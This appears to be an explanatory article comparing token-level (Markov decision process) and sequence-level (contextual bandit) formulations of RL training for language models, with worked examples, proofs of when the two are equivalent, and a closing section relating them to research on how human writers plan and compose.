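# Token-level and sequence-level formulations of language generation as a decision problem

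## What are the two ways of describing a language model's choices?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large language models. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces an output, a person or a scoring program gives it a numerical rating called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more likely.

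Reinforcement learning was developed on problems such as games and robot control, where a single action is easy to identify, such as a move on the board or a turn of a joint. Writing has no such obvious unit. One can describe the model as acting each time it adds a word, so that a one-page letter is a chain of several hundred actions, or as acting once, by producing the whole letter. Researchers use both descriptions, sometimes in the same paper, and which one they use affects how a training method divides the credit for a good text and how far it can reuse old samples. In both descriptions, "action" and "choice" are technical terms for an item drawn from a list according to probabilities, and they don't imply that the model deliberates.

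### Tokens and sampling

The unit that a language model emits at one step is a *token*: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens of thousands of entries. At each step the model takes in the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus all tokens written so far, and computes a raw score for every token on the list. A formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, use it for a translation model, and in slightly simplified notation it reads

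$$\pi(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(o_w)}{\sum_{v}\exp(o_v)}$$

where $o_w$ is the score of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

The software around the model uses these probabilities to pick a token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It then adds the token to the prefix and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end token, which marks the response as complete, or the text reaches a length limit.

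Sampling matters for reinforcement learning because the algorithm would have nothing to compare if the model always gave the same answer to a prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a sharply peaked distribution mostly yields the outputs the model already ranks highest, while a nearly flat one yields almost random text. They say learning should move from the flat distribution towards the peaked one.

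For example, suppose a prompt asks for the opening of a formal letter to a customer named Anna. The model writes "Dear" or "Hey", then "Anna" or "Bob". Each word is one token, and the text always stops after the second, so the example needs no end token. The *reference model*, the model that training starts from, gives probability 0.5 to each greeting and, after either greeting, 0.5 to each name. The reader's reward is 1 for "Dear Anna" and 0 for the other three openings.

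### One token as the action

The usual model for a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and a reward. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters.

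*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) maps text generation onto these parts to give the *token-level formulation*. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, which gives the next state. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token after any prefix. The reward comes with the end token and is zero before it. An *episode* is one complete run from prompt to end token, and its *horizon* is the number of actions in it, which is the length of the response in tokens.

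*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the last token alone carries too little of the history to be a Markov state, so the state is the entire prefix. The greetings "Dear Anna" and "Hey Anna" end in the same token but earn different rewards, so a state consisting only of "Anna" could not determine the reward.

Papers define the state differently. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, use their network's vector encoding of the text so far. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) treats the history of tokens as an observation of an underlying state, which makes the decision process "partially observable". For most purposes these definitions are equivalent, and using the prefix as the state is simplest.

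The transitions in this decision process are deterministic, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, because appending a token always has the same result. In a board game, by contrast, a player does not know how the opponent will reply, and a robot's wheel may slip. The language model never has to learn how its environment reacts, and once the prompt is given, all the randomness in an episode comes from sampling.

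The basic token-level formulation gives one reward, at the end of the response, as in the greetings example. But a Markov decision process can give a reward after every action, and some authors adopt the token-level view for that reason. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the usual score for a whole response with a reward function on tokens, and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) looks for ways to design such rewards so that learning becomes easier.

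### The whole response as the action

The second description is a *contextual bandit*, a variant of the bandit problem, which is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the textbook bandit problem, a gambler facing a row of slot machines wants to win as much as possible without knowing which machine pays best. After each play, the gambler learns what the chosen machine paid but not what the others would have paid. In a contextual bandit, each round begins with some information, the context, which may affect which machine is best. The learner sees the context, takes one action, and receives one reward, which ends the round. The next context does not depend on the learner's action.

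In the *sequence-level formulation*, the prompt is the context, the whole response is a single action, and one reward follows, with no intermediate states or transitions. The survey calls this formulation trajectory-wise, a trajectory being the full record of an episode, and calls the Markov decision process token-wise. Kreutzer and colleagues reach the same formulation by describing bandit learning as reinforcement learning on a decision process with a single state.

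The bandit view has a simpler structure but a much larger set of actions. The greetings example has four actions, but Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a twenty-token translation with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible outputs, of which the learner gets to try one. No algorithm can keep a separate tally for each output, as it could for each machine in a row of slot machines, so the learner needs a way to give every response a probability without listing them all.

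The language model supplies it through the *chain rule* of probability. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Under the reference model, "Dear Anna" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as does each of the other three greetings. The expected reward is therefore 0.25 whether we treat the response as two token choices, each with probability 0.5, or as one choice among four equally likely greetings.

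The probability of each token can depend on the tokens before it. After some training, the model might give "Dear" a probability of 0.8 and "Hey" 0.2, and then give "Anna" 0.9 after "Dear" but only 0.6 after "Hey". The probability of "Dear Anna" is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and that of "Hey Anna" is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. These products become tiny for long texts (twenty tokens at 0.5 each give about one in a million), so programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

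| | Token-level formulation | Sequence-level formulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy responds to | the prefix | the prompt |
| One action | the next token | the whole response |
| After the action | the token joins the prefix | the episode ends |
| Reward | at the end token | after the only action |
| Actions per episode | the response length in tokens | 1 |
| Letter to Anna | two choices, each between two words | one choice among four greetings |

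*DPO Meets PPO* argues that the bandit formulation fails to capture how language models write, one token after another, because its policy maps a prompt to a distribution over sentences. This is a fair criticism of the definition, since a contextual bandit doesn't specify an order of writing. But the same language model can serve as the policy in both formulations. By the chain rule, its token probabilities define a distribution over whole responses, so a researcher can sample a response token by token and treat it as a single action. The definitions differ in whether one step is a token or a whole response. Showing that the two problems are equivalent in every respect requires a proof and some conditions.

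### Where the two views came from

The token-level view entered language processing through structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts composite objects such as translations or parse trees. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, proposed predicting the parts of such an object in turn, using the input and all earlier predictions. Their algorithm, SEARN, treats the task as a search through partial outputs. To score a choice at a given point, it makes the choice, lets the current predictor finish the output, measures the error of the result, and subtracts the error that the best available choice would have led to. They took the word "policy" from reinforcement learning because the predictor's outputs affect the inputs it meets later. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*,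 credited Daumé's group with first casting structured prediction as reinforcement learning and applied the idea to neural text generators. The next word is the action, and the reward is an automatic score that compares the finished text with one written by a person. The "sequence level" in the title refers to this score, since each action is still a single word. At every word, the method also fits a prediction of the final reward. On German-English translation it reached 20.73 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 17.74 for ordinary next-word training. The method had to start from a model that could already generate text, because reinforcement learning that started from random choices never converged in reasonable time.

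The sequence-level view grew out of a practical question about what feedback users can give. Someone who reads a machine translation can rate it far faster than they can write a correct one. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) built a learner that receives a sentence, outputs one translation and gets one score for it, without seeing the correct translation or the scores of alternatives. They distinguish their model from earlier reinforcement learning on language, which they describe as "a sequence of states" with actions and rewards at each. In their experiment, an automatic score stood in for the user, and the learner only re-ranked candidates from an existing translation system, so it chose whole translations from a list. BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.258 to 0.271, compared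 with 0.285 for a system with full training data from the target domain. Kreutzer and colleagues then applied the method to neural networks, with gains of up to 5.89 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Their network samples a translation word by word instead of choosing from a list, and the learner multiplies the gradient for the entire output by a single score.

### How training from human feedback mixed them

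Nguyen and colleagues had already combined the two descriptions in 2017. They treated translation as a bandit problem, with one rating per sentence, then solved it as a decision process over words by estimating the expected rating after each prefix. The same combination became standard when OpenAI's researchers began training language models on human preferences. An early paper of theirs, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), applied it to summarizing and to continuing a text in a given style.

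The recipe that followed has three stages. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. Then PPO (proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that keeps each update of the policy small) trains the language model to score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this recipe to summarize Reddit posts, and they switch between the two views within a few lines. The policy "generates a token of text at each 'time step'", while the output of the reward model is "a reward for the entire summary". A footnote adds, in token-level terms, that the reward model gives no reward at intermediate steps, the episode ends when the policy emits the end token, and the discount factor is 1, so later rewards are not reduced.

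The token-level half of the method affects training because PPO, as Stiennon and colleagues used it, trains a *value function*, which estimates the expected final reward from a given prefix under a given policy. For the letter to Anna, under the reference model, the true values are 0.25 before the first word, 0.5 after "Dear" and 0 after "Hey". PPO uses such estimates to evaluate individual tokens. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model, so a model trained to score finished summaries became the starting point for scoring unfinished ones. Human judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had trained only on examples. Every such run used both the token-level and sequence-level halves of the method, so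 these figures don't show which half was responsible for the improvement.

Work on instruction following used the same mixture. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, says that "the environment is a bandit environment" that presents a customer's prompt, receives a response, returns the reward and ends the episode. But it also adds a penalty "at each token", based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model. The value function is again initialized from the reward model.

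Is that a contradiction? The word "bandit" in this passage describes the environment, which sees only a prompt and a finished response. The penalty and the value function belong to the learning algorithm, which can look inside the response. The penalty itself fits either description, and in their formula for the training objective Ouyang and colleagues write it for the whole response, as a multiple of

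$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. Take the partly trained model from above, which writes "Dear Anna" with probability 0.72 where the reference model has 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.06. Token by token, the ratios are 0.8/0.5 for "Dear" and 0.9/0.5 for "Anna", with logarithms 0.47 and 0.59, which add up to the same 1.06. By the chain rule the sum is always the same. What changes is when the learner hears about it: in two instalments, one of them before the text is complete, or in one lump at the end.

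Later papers often repeated this mixture without comment. *The Alignment Ceiling* defines its decision process per token, with the next token as the action, but a few sentences later it calls the full sequence the action and the problem "contextual bandits". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) contains nearly the same passage. Together, the two definitions leave it unclear whether a response is one action or many. Other papers use notation to separate them. For example, *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses $x$ and $y$ for the bandit framing, and $s$ and $a$ for token-level states and actions.

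In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) instead assigns the two descriptions to different stages of training. He calls instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers, "a per-token update", and describes training from human feedback as tuning completions at the level of the response. That is accurate about the feedback, since raters and reward models usually judge complete answers. But both stages update the same parameters, which still only set the probability of the next token.

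## When do the two descriptions define the same problem?

A decision problem consists of the available choices and a measure of success. The token-level and sequence-level formulations divide up the choices differently, but they measure success in the same way if the reward is given once, at the end of the response, and is not discounted. Proving this takes little more than the chain rule of probability and the fact that appending a token has only one possible result.

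### Expected reward

Take a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of which is the end token. In the token-level formulation, this response is an episode that passes through the states $x$, $(x, y_1)$, $(x, y_1, y_2)$ and so on. The tokens determine all of these states, so each complete response corresponds to exactly one episode. The only factors in the probability of that episode are the model's own token probabilities, and by the chain rule their product is $\pi(y \mid x)$. The rewards along the way add up to $R(x,y)$, the reward for the finished response, because all but the last are zero. Therefore

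$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] = \sum_y \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big) R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The left side is the expected reward of the Markov decision process, and the right side is that of the bandit.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states this equality on the condition that the model stops writing with probability 1. Otherwise some probability would go to endless texts, which never receive a reward and don't appear in the list of complete responses. In practice, a maximum length ensures that the condition holds.

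The equality holds for every policy, so any two models rank in the same order under both formulations, and the best model a developer can train is the same under both. The equality also holds when there is a reward at every token, as long as the rewards are undiscounted and the sequence-level reward is their sum.

### Log-loss and KL divergence

Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters until recorded texts have as high a probability as possible. The usual measure is the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. Taking logarithms in the chain rule gives

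$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the log-loss of the whole response, and the right side is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens. The two sides are the same function of the parameters, so they have the same gradient and minimum. If the training text is "Dear Anna", the reference model's loss is 0.693 for each word, or 1.386 in total, which is also $-\log 0.25$.

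This calculation uses *teacher forcing*, which means the model predicts each token from the recorded prefix, even where it would have written something else. Under teacher forcing, the average improvement over individual tokens equals the improvement on the whole text divided by its number of tokens. *RLP* (2025) extends this result to a model that writes out reasoning before each prediction.

The two descriptions can define different problems when a program divides the loss of each response by its length before averaging over responses, as some do. Compared with a plain sum of the losses, this gives a ten-token response ten times the weight of a hundred-token response. The model that minimizes this weighted loss writes short responses more often than the people in the data did.

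KL divergence splits in a similar way. For whole responses it is the average, over responses that the current model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference model's. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, and averaging each term over the possible next tokens turns it into the KL divergence at that prefix:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

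The partly trained model from earlier gives "Dear" 0.8, then "Anna" 0.9 after "Dear" and 0.6 after "Hey". Its divergence from the reference model is 0.193 at the first word. At the second word it is 0.368 after "Dear" and 0.020 after "Hey", which averages to 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.298, so the total over both words is 0.491. The divergence computed directly over the four complete greetings is also 0.491, with probabilities of 0.72, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08 under the partly trained model and 0.25 each under the reference model.

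According to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), the equality requires the same distribution over terminating sequences on both sides, with matching token probabilities. In the greetings example, the average over second words must therefore weight the prefixes by the trained model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. If the prefixes came from the reference model, which writes "Dear" and "Hey" equally often, the total would be 0.387.

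Because the divergence is a sum over tokens, it grows with length. As *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* points out, a divergence of $\epsilon$ at each token adds up to $T\epsilon$ over a response of $T$ tokens. At 0.01 per token, the total is 0.5 for a 50-token reply and 10 for a 1,000-token essay. A penalty on the divergence that hardly matters for the reply could outweigh any reward between 0 and 1 for the essay, so developers may need to change the penalty's weight when responses get longer.

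### The REINFORCE gradient

To improve a model, an algorithm needs the gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. The oldest method for this is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

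The middle expression is the bandit version, which samples a response, observes its reward, and raises the response's log-probability in proportion to that reward. The last expression raises the log-probability of every token in proportion to the full reward, so the same program implements both.

The token-level formulation also allows a different weight for each token, namely the expected final reward given the prefix and that token, usually written $Q$. This leaves the average unchanged because $Q$ is defined as the average of $R$ over the current model's possible continuations.

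Suppose a single parameter controls the choice between "Dear" and "Hey", and at its current value the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for "Dear" and −0.5 for "Hey". In the bandit version, only "Dear Anna" gets a reward of 1, and it comes up a quarter of the time, so the gradient is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125. With token weights, "Dear" has $Q = 0.5$ and comes up half the time, while "Hey" has $Q = 0$, so the gradient is also 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the sample "Dear Bob" produces no update in the bandit version, while with token weights it still raises the probability of "Dear". The choice of weights therefore affects how noisy the updates are, but not their average.

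### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers rarely maximize the reward alone. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving the reference model, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Both terms of the objective have the same value in the token-level and sequence-level formulations, so the objective does too. The policy that maximizes it has an exact formula, which one can derive from either formulation.

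In the sequence-level derivation, there is one choice among all responses. Define a candidate distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and normalizing:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that this is the unique optimum by rewriting the objective. From the definition, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi^* - R/\beta + \log Z$. Substituting this into the penalty cancels the reward, and the objective becomes

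$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. Zhang uses the model that generated the training samples as the reference model, but the proof works for any reference that gives every response a positive probability.

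For the letter to Anna at $\beta = 1$, "Dear Anna" has weight 0.25 × e = 0.680, and each of the other three greetings has weight 0.25. The weights sum to 1.430, so "Dear Anna" has probability 0.680/1.430 = 0.475 and the others have 0.175 each. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy greedier. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of "Dear Anna" is more than 0.999, while at $\beta = 10$ it is only 0.269, barely above the reference model's 0.25.

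The token-level derivation works backwards from the end of the response. A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With the KL penalty the equations are

$$Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s, a), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

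where $V^*(s,a)$ is the value of the prefix $s$ with token $a$ appended, and the value of a finished response is its reward. Each step solves the same one-choice problem as before, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. These are the *soft* Bellman equations, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials replaces the maximum in the ordinary equations for an optimal policy. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the soft values approach the ordinary optimal ones.

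In the greetings example, the soft value after "Dear" is log(0.5 × e + 0.5 × 1) = 0.620. After "Hey" it is 0, since both names have zero reward there. At the prompt it is log(0.5 × 1.859 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.357, where 1.859 is e^0.620. The model should therefore write "Dear" with probability 0.5 × 1.859/1.430 = 0.650, and then "Anna" with probability 0.5 × e/1.859 = 0.731. Their product is 0.475, the same as before.

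This always works. When one multiplies the optimal token probabilities along a response, the value of each intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the exponent, and cancels. What remains is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(x,y) - V^*(x))/\beta}$$

Exponentiating the equation for $V^*$ shows that $e^{V^*/\beta}$ at a prefix is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the reference model. Applying this repeatedly, from the end of the response back to the prompt, shows that $e^{V^*(x)/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all responses, which is $Z(x)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, starts from the response-level formula. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* rederives DPO from the soft Bellman equations.

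The values have to be the soft ones. Under the reference model, the ordinary value of "Dear" is 0.5, because the name that follows is right half the time. The soft value of 0.620 takes into account that the improved model will pick "Anna" with probability 0.731 and will pay a KL penalty of 0.111 for doing so. Using ordinary values in the token-level formula leads to a different policy:

| Greeting | Reference model | Optimum, from whole responses | Optimum, from soft values | Policy from ordinary values |
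|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Anna | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475 | 0.622 × 0.731 = 0.455 |
| Dear Bob | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.650 × 0.269 = 0.175 | 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.167 |
| Hey Anna | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.350 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189 |
| Hey Bob | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.350 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189 |

The difference lowers the penalized objective only slightly here, from 0.357 to 0.356. Zhang's main method uses this other target by design, because the rewards of finished samples are enough to compute its gradient. Fitting the exact optimum token by token would require the soft value of every prefix. Fitting it to whole responses requires only the soft value of the prompt, but a single response isn't enough to estimate that value.

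### Why the number of responses matters

The sequence-level formulation lists responses as actions without representing any relation between them, such as the word that "Dear Anna" and "Dear Bob" share. This doesn't matter with four greetings, because a learner can try them all.

Breaking a response into tokens doesn't by itself make the decision problem small. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write data-science code with a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and a length of 256, which allows about $10^{1153}$ different outputs. They argue that choosing token by token reduces this number to 256 × 32,016, or about 8 million. But that counts only the options along a single path. The choice at each step depends on the prefix, and there are still exponentially many prefixes.

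Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, turned this point into a theorem. In their setting, a user sends a query, and the learner picks tokens one at a time without being able to take any back. When the text is complete, the learner sees a noisy score. They measure *regret*, the total shortfall over all rounds compared with always giving the best response. Without further assumptions, even if the query never changes, any learner faces a case in which its regret is at least of the order of

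$$\min\big(\sqrt{n^L\, T},\; T\big)$$

Here $n$ is the vocabulary size, $L$ the maximum length and $T$ the number of rounds (above, it was the length of a response). The proof treats each sequence as a separate slot machine. Until $T$ reaches about $n^L$, the regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner hardly improves.

When the query changes from round to round, Shin and colleagues assume that the score is a linear function of an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. The learner then has to learn one fixed set of weights instead of a separate score for each response. This assumption alone isn't enough, because a wrong first token can ruin everything that follows, and the learner may not be able to detect the mistake early.

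They also assume that adding the same token to two texts of equal length does not widen the gap between their scores. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, regret grows only in proportion to $L$, and more slowly than the number of rounds. For a fixed query, their algorithm tries every possible first token several times, each time ending the text right after it, and keeps the token with the best average score. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. The assumption also implies that greedy decoding, which always takes the most promising next token, is nearly optimal.

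This assumption can fail even for the greetings. If the reader rates a bare "Dear" and a bare "Hey" both 0, the gap between them is 0, but adding "Anna" to both makes it 1. An algorithm that tests first words alone would find no difference between them. Similarly, "Take five" and "Take fifty" may seem equally unhelpful until the next word is "pills". Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on two standard datasets by comparing embeddings from the model Llama3-8B-Instruct. On average, texts that shared more final tokens had closer embeddings. But the theorem requires the inequality to hold for every pair of texts, and embedding distance isn't the same as a user's rating. Shin and colleagues also mention that sampling can beat greedy decoding in open-ended creative writing, and conjecture that the assumption's plausibility depends on the task.

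In practice, the structure comes mostly from the language model. Its token probabilities all depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes "Dear Anna" more likely will probably also make "Dear" more likely in a letter to someone else. Pretraining has also concentrated the probability on sensible texts, which fits Ranzato and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning from a random start never converged in reasonable time. Neither formulation's definition includes this structure, but both benefit from it when the policy is a language model.

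### What breaks the equivalence

A discount factor below 1 can make the two formulations favor different answers. It shrinks a reward for every step that passes before the reward arrives, and the token-level formulation counts each token as a step. With a factor of 0.99, a 200-token answer that earns 1 is worth 0.135 at the first token, while a 100-token answer that earns 0.5 is worth 0.185, so the token-level learner prefers the worse answer. The sequence-level formulation treats each answer as a single step, so it favors the better one. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* that the discrepancy grows with the number of tokens and disappears when the factor is 1. They study agents that take many actions in a row, each a short text. Some discounting of the future may be desirable in that setting, so they discount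 between complete actions but not between the tokens within one.

The formula for the optimum no longer holds when random events occur during the response. Suppose a model sends one query to a search tool, which returns a useful page half the time, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the formula for whole responses gives the useful outcome a probability of 0.731, which no policy can achieve because the model doesn't control the tool. Zhang explains that the soft Bellman equations remain correct if they average over the tool's outputs before comparing the model's actions.

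The remaining breaks come from the algorithms that people use to solve the problem:

- Estimated values: replacing the observed reward with a learned value function brings that function's errors into every token's update, and Han and Hu note that the values of prefixes are often hard to estimate.
- Stale samples: if an older model wrote the responses, correcting each token separately by its likelihood ratio follows the gradient of a substitute objective, which *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one.
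- Per-token clipping: capping the likelihood ratio of each token reduces noise at the price of bias, as Han and Hu explain, and it doesn't cap the ratio of the response, since two tokens at a cap of 1.2 already multiply to 1.44.
- Token losses other than log-loss: the chain rule turns products into sums of logarithms but does nothing for squares, so if a model's log-probabilities are off by 0.3 on one token and by −0.3 on the next, the squared error is 0 for the response and 0.18 for the tokens.

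## Which description fits how people write?

The chain rule converts any probability distribution over whole texts into a series of next-token probabilities, and back again. Writers could therefore produce the same collection of letters whether they chose word by word or had each letter ready in advance, so finding out which they did requires watching them write. According to *Fluency in Writing*, a printed text normally doesn't even show where the writer paused.

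If the token-level formulation described how people write, a writer would choose each small unit based only on the assignment and the text so far. If the writer reached the same words twice on the same assignment, each possible next word would have the same probability both times. The writer also couldn't delete anything, because the only action is to add a unit at the end. If the sequence-level formulation described how people write, a writer would choose the whole text at once, and typing would only record it.

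### Plans and goals

The psychologist John R. Hayes and the writing researcher Linda Flower studied writers by asking them to think aloud. Their 1981 article, *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, divides writing into planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Writers move between these processes in no fixed order and build a network of goals that they keep changing as they write.

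In a typical session described in Hayes and Flower's *A Cognitive Model of the Writing Process in Adults* (1983), the writer sat in a quiet office with pencil, paper and a tape recorder, opened an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience, and talked while writing for about an hour. One part of the project compared twelve people, six of them professional writers, who wrote on topics such as "My Job" for teenage readers.

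None of the twelve writers covered the topics in exactly the order they had planned. One professional made a fairly full outline, and his essay was about eight times as long. The word "age" became 58 words, and the note "snapper line" became a 53-word conclusion. While writing, he dropped one planned section as repetitious and decided that another topic was really two. Another writer began a sentence by saying that the biggest mistake beginners make is writing down whatever comes to mind, but by the end of the sentence had changed the mistake to failing to look ahead.

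These writers hadn't settled the whole text at once, but they also weren't working only from the page. "Snapper line" is a goal that has no content yet, and a remark such as "better keep it simple" can affect every sentence of an essay without appearing in any of them. The token-level formulation could include the assignment in the prompt, but the writers also set themselves new goals halfway through. A decision process in which the page shows only part of the state would describe them better.

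Writers also differ in how much they plan. *Writing Traits* (Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues, 2026) contrasts John Irving, who said he always knew what he was going to say before he started, with Joan Didion, who described her fiction as growing out of a first sentence. To find out whether such differences are stable, the researchers had 30 university students write three argumentative essays each, at least a week apart, while software recorded every keystroke and a camera tracked their eyes. They sorted the 90 sessions into three groups using 17 measures of pausing, revising, rereading and writing out of order. Sixteen students stayed in the same group all three times and the others switched once, which is much more consistent than chance would predict. So one formulation may be less wrong for some people than for others, at least within one kind of essay. But even Irving, who planned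 the story in advance, still chose the wording as he wrote.

### Writing in bursts

Hayes and Flower also studied how their twelve writers composed sentences. A writer would propose part of a sentence aloud, judge it, then keep it or try something else. The parts averaged 9.29 words, with 2.78 proposed per sentence, and about three-quarters of the proposed words made it into the final version. Nine English words are about a dozen tokens for a typical language model, and the essays ran from roughly 300 to 900 words, so the writers worked in units much larger than a token and much smaller than the whole essay.

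Kaufer, Hayes and Flower published this finding in 1986, probably from the same recordings, since the figures match. *Linguistic forms at the process-product interface* (Olive and Cislaru, 2015) describes the 1986 study as the first of *bursts*, the stretches of text that a writer produces between two pauses. The skilled writers' bursts were about four words longer than the others', and bursts tended to end where a clause ended. In the 1983 report, the four professionals who proposed the longest pieces also wrote the four essays that a panel of judges rated best, while the two who proposed short ones came ninth and tenth. This is only suggestive, since there were twelve writers. The measurement is also rough, because when a second rater measured one writer's pieces, the average was 7.30 words instead of 9.26.

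Writers seem to compose each sentence from beginning to end. In Hayes and Flower's model, the writer judges each proposed piece and either adds it to the end of the sentence so far or clears the sentence and starts over. They believed that writers rarely or never hold a piece that is detached from the beginning. Two-thirds of the recorded segments in which someone was composing a sentence included rereading the part already written, and only 8% included rereading an earlier sentence. This is the best support for the token-level formulation from research on writing, though writers add phrases or clauses rather than tokens. Ordinary sampling also lacks the judging step, since the software adds every token it draws to the text. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) treats the gap between what writers propose and what they write down as evidence that they edit sentences before putting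 them on paper.

Thinking aloud may change how people write. *Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing* (Vasylets and Marín, 2025) relays the concern that it makes writers pause longer and more often. Many later studies therefore use software that logs keystrokes, and most count any gap of at least two seconds as a pause. These studies also distinguish bursts of writing that end in a pause from those that end when the writer starts to revise.

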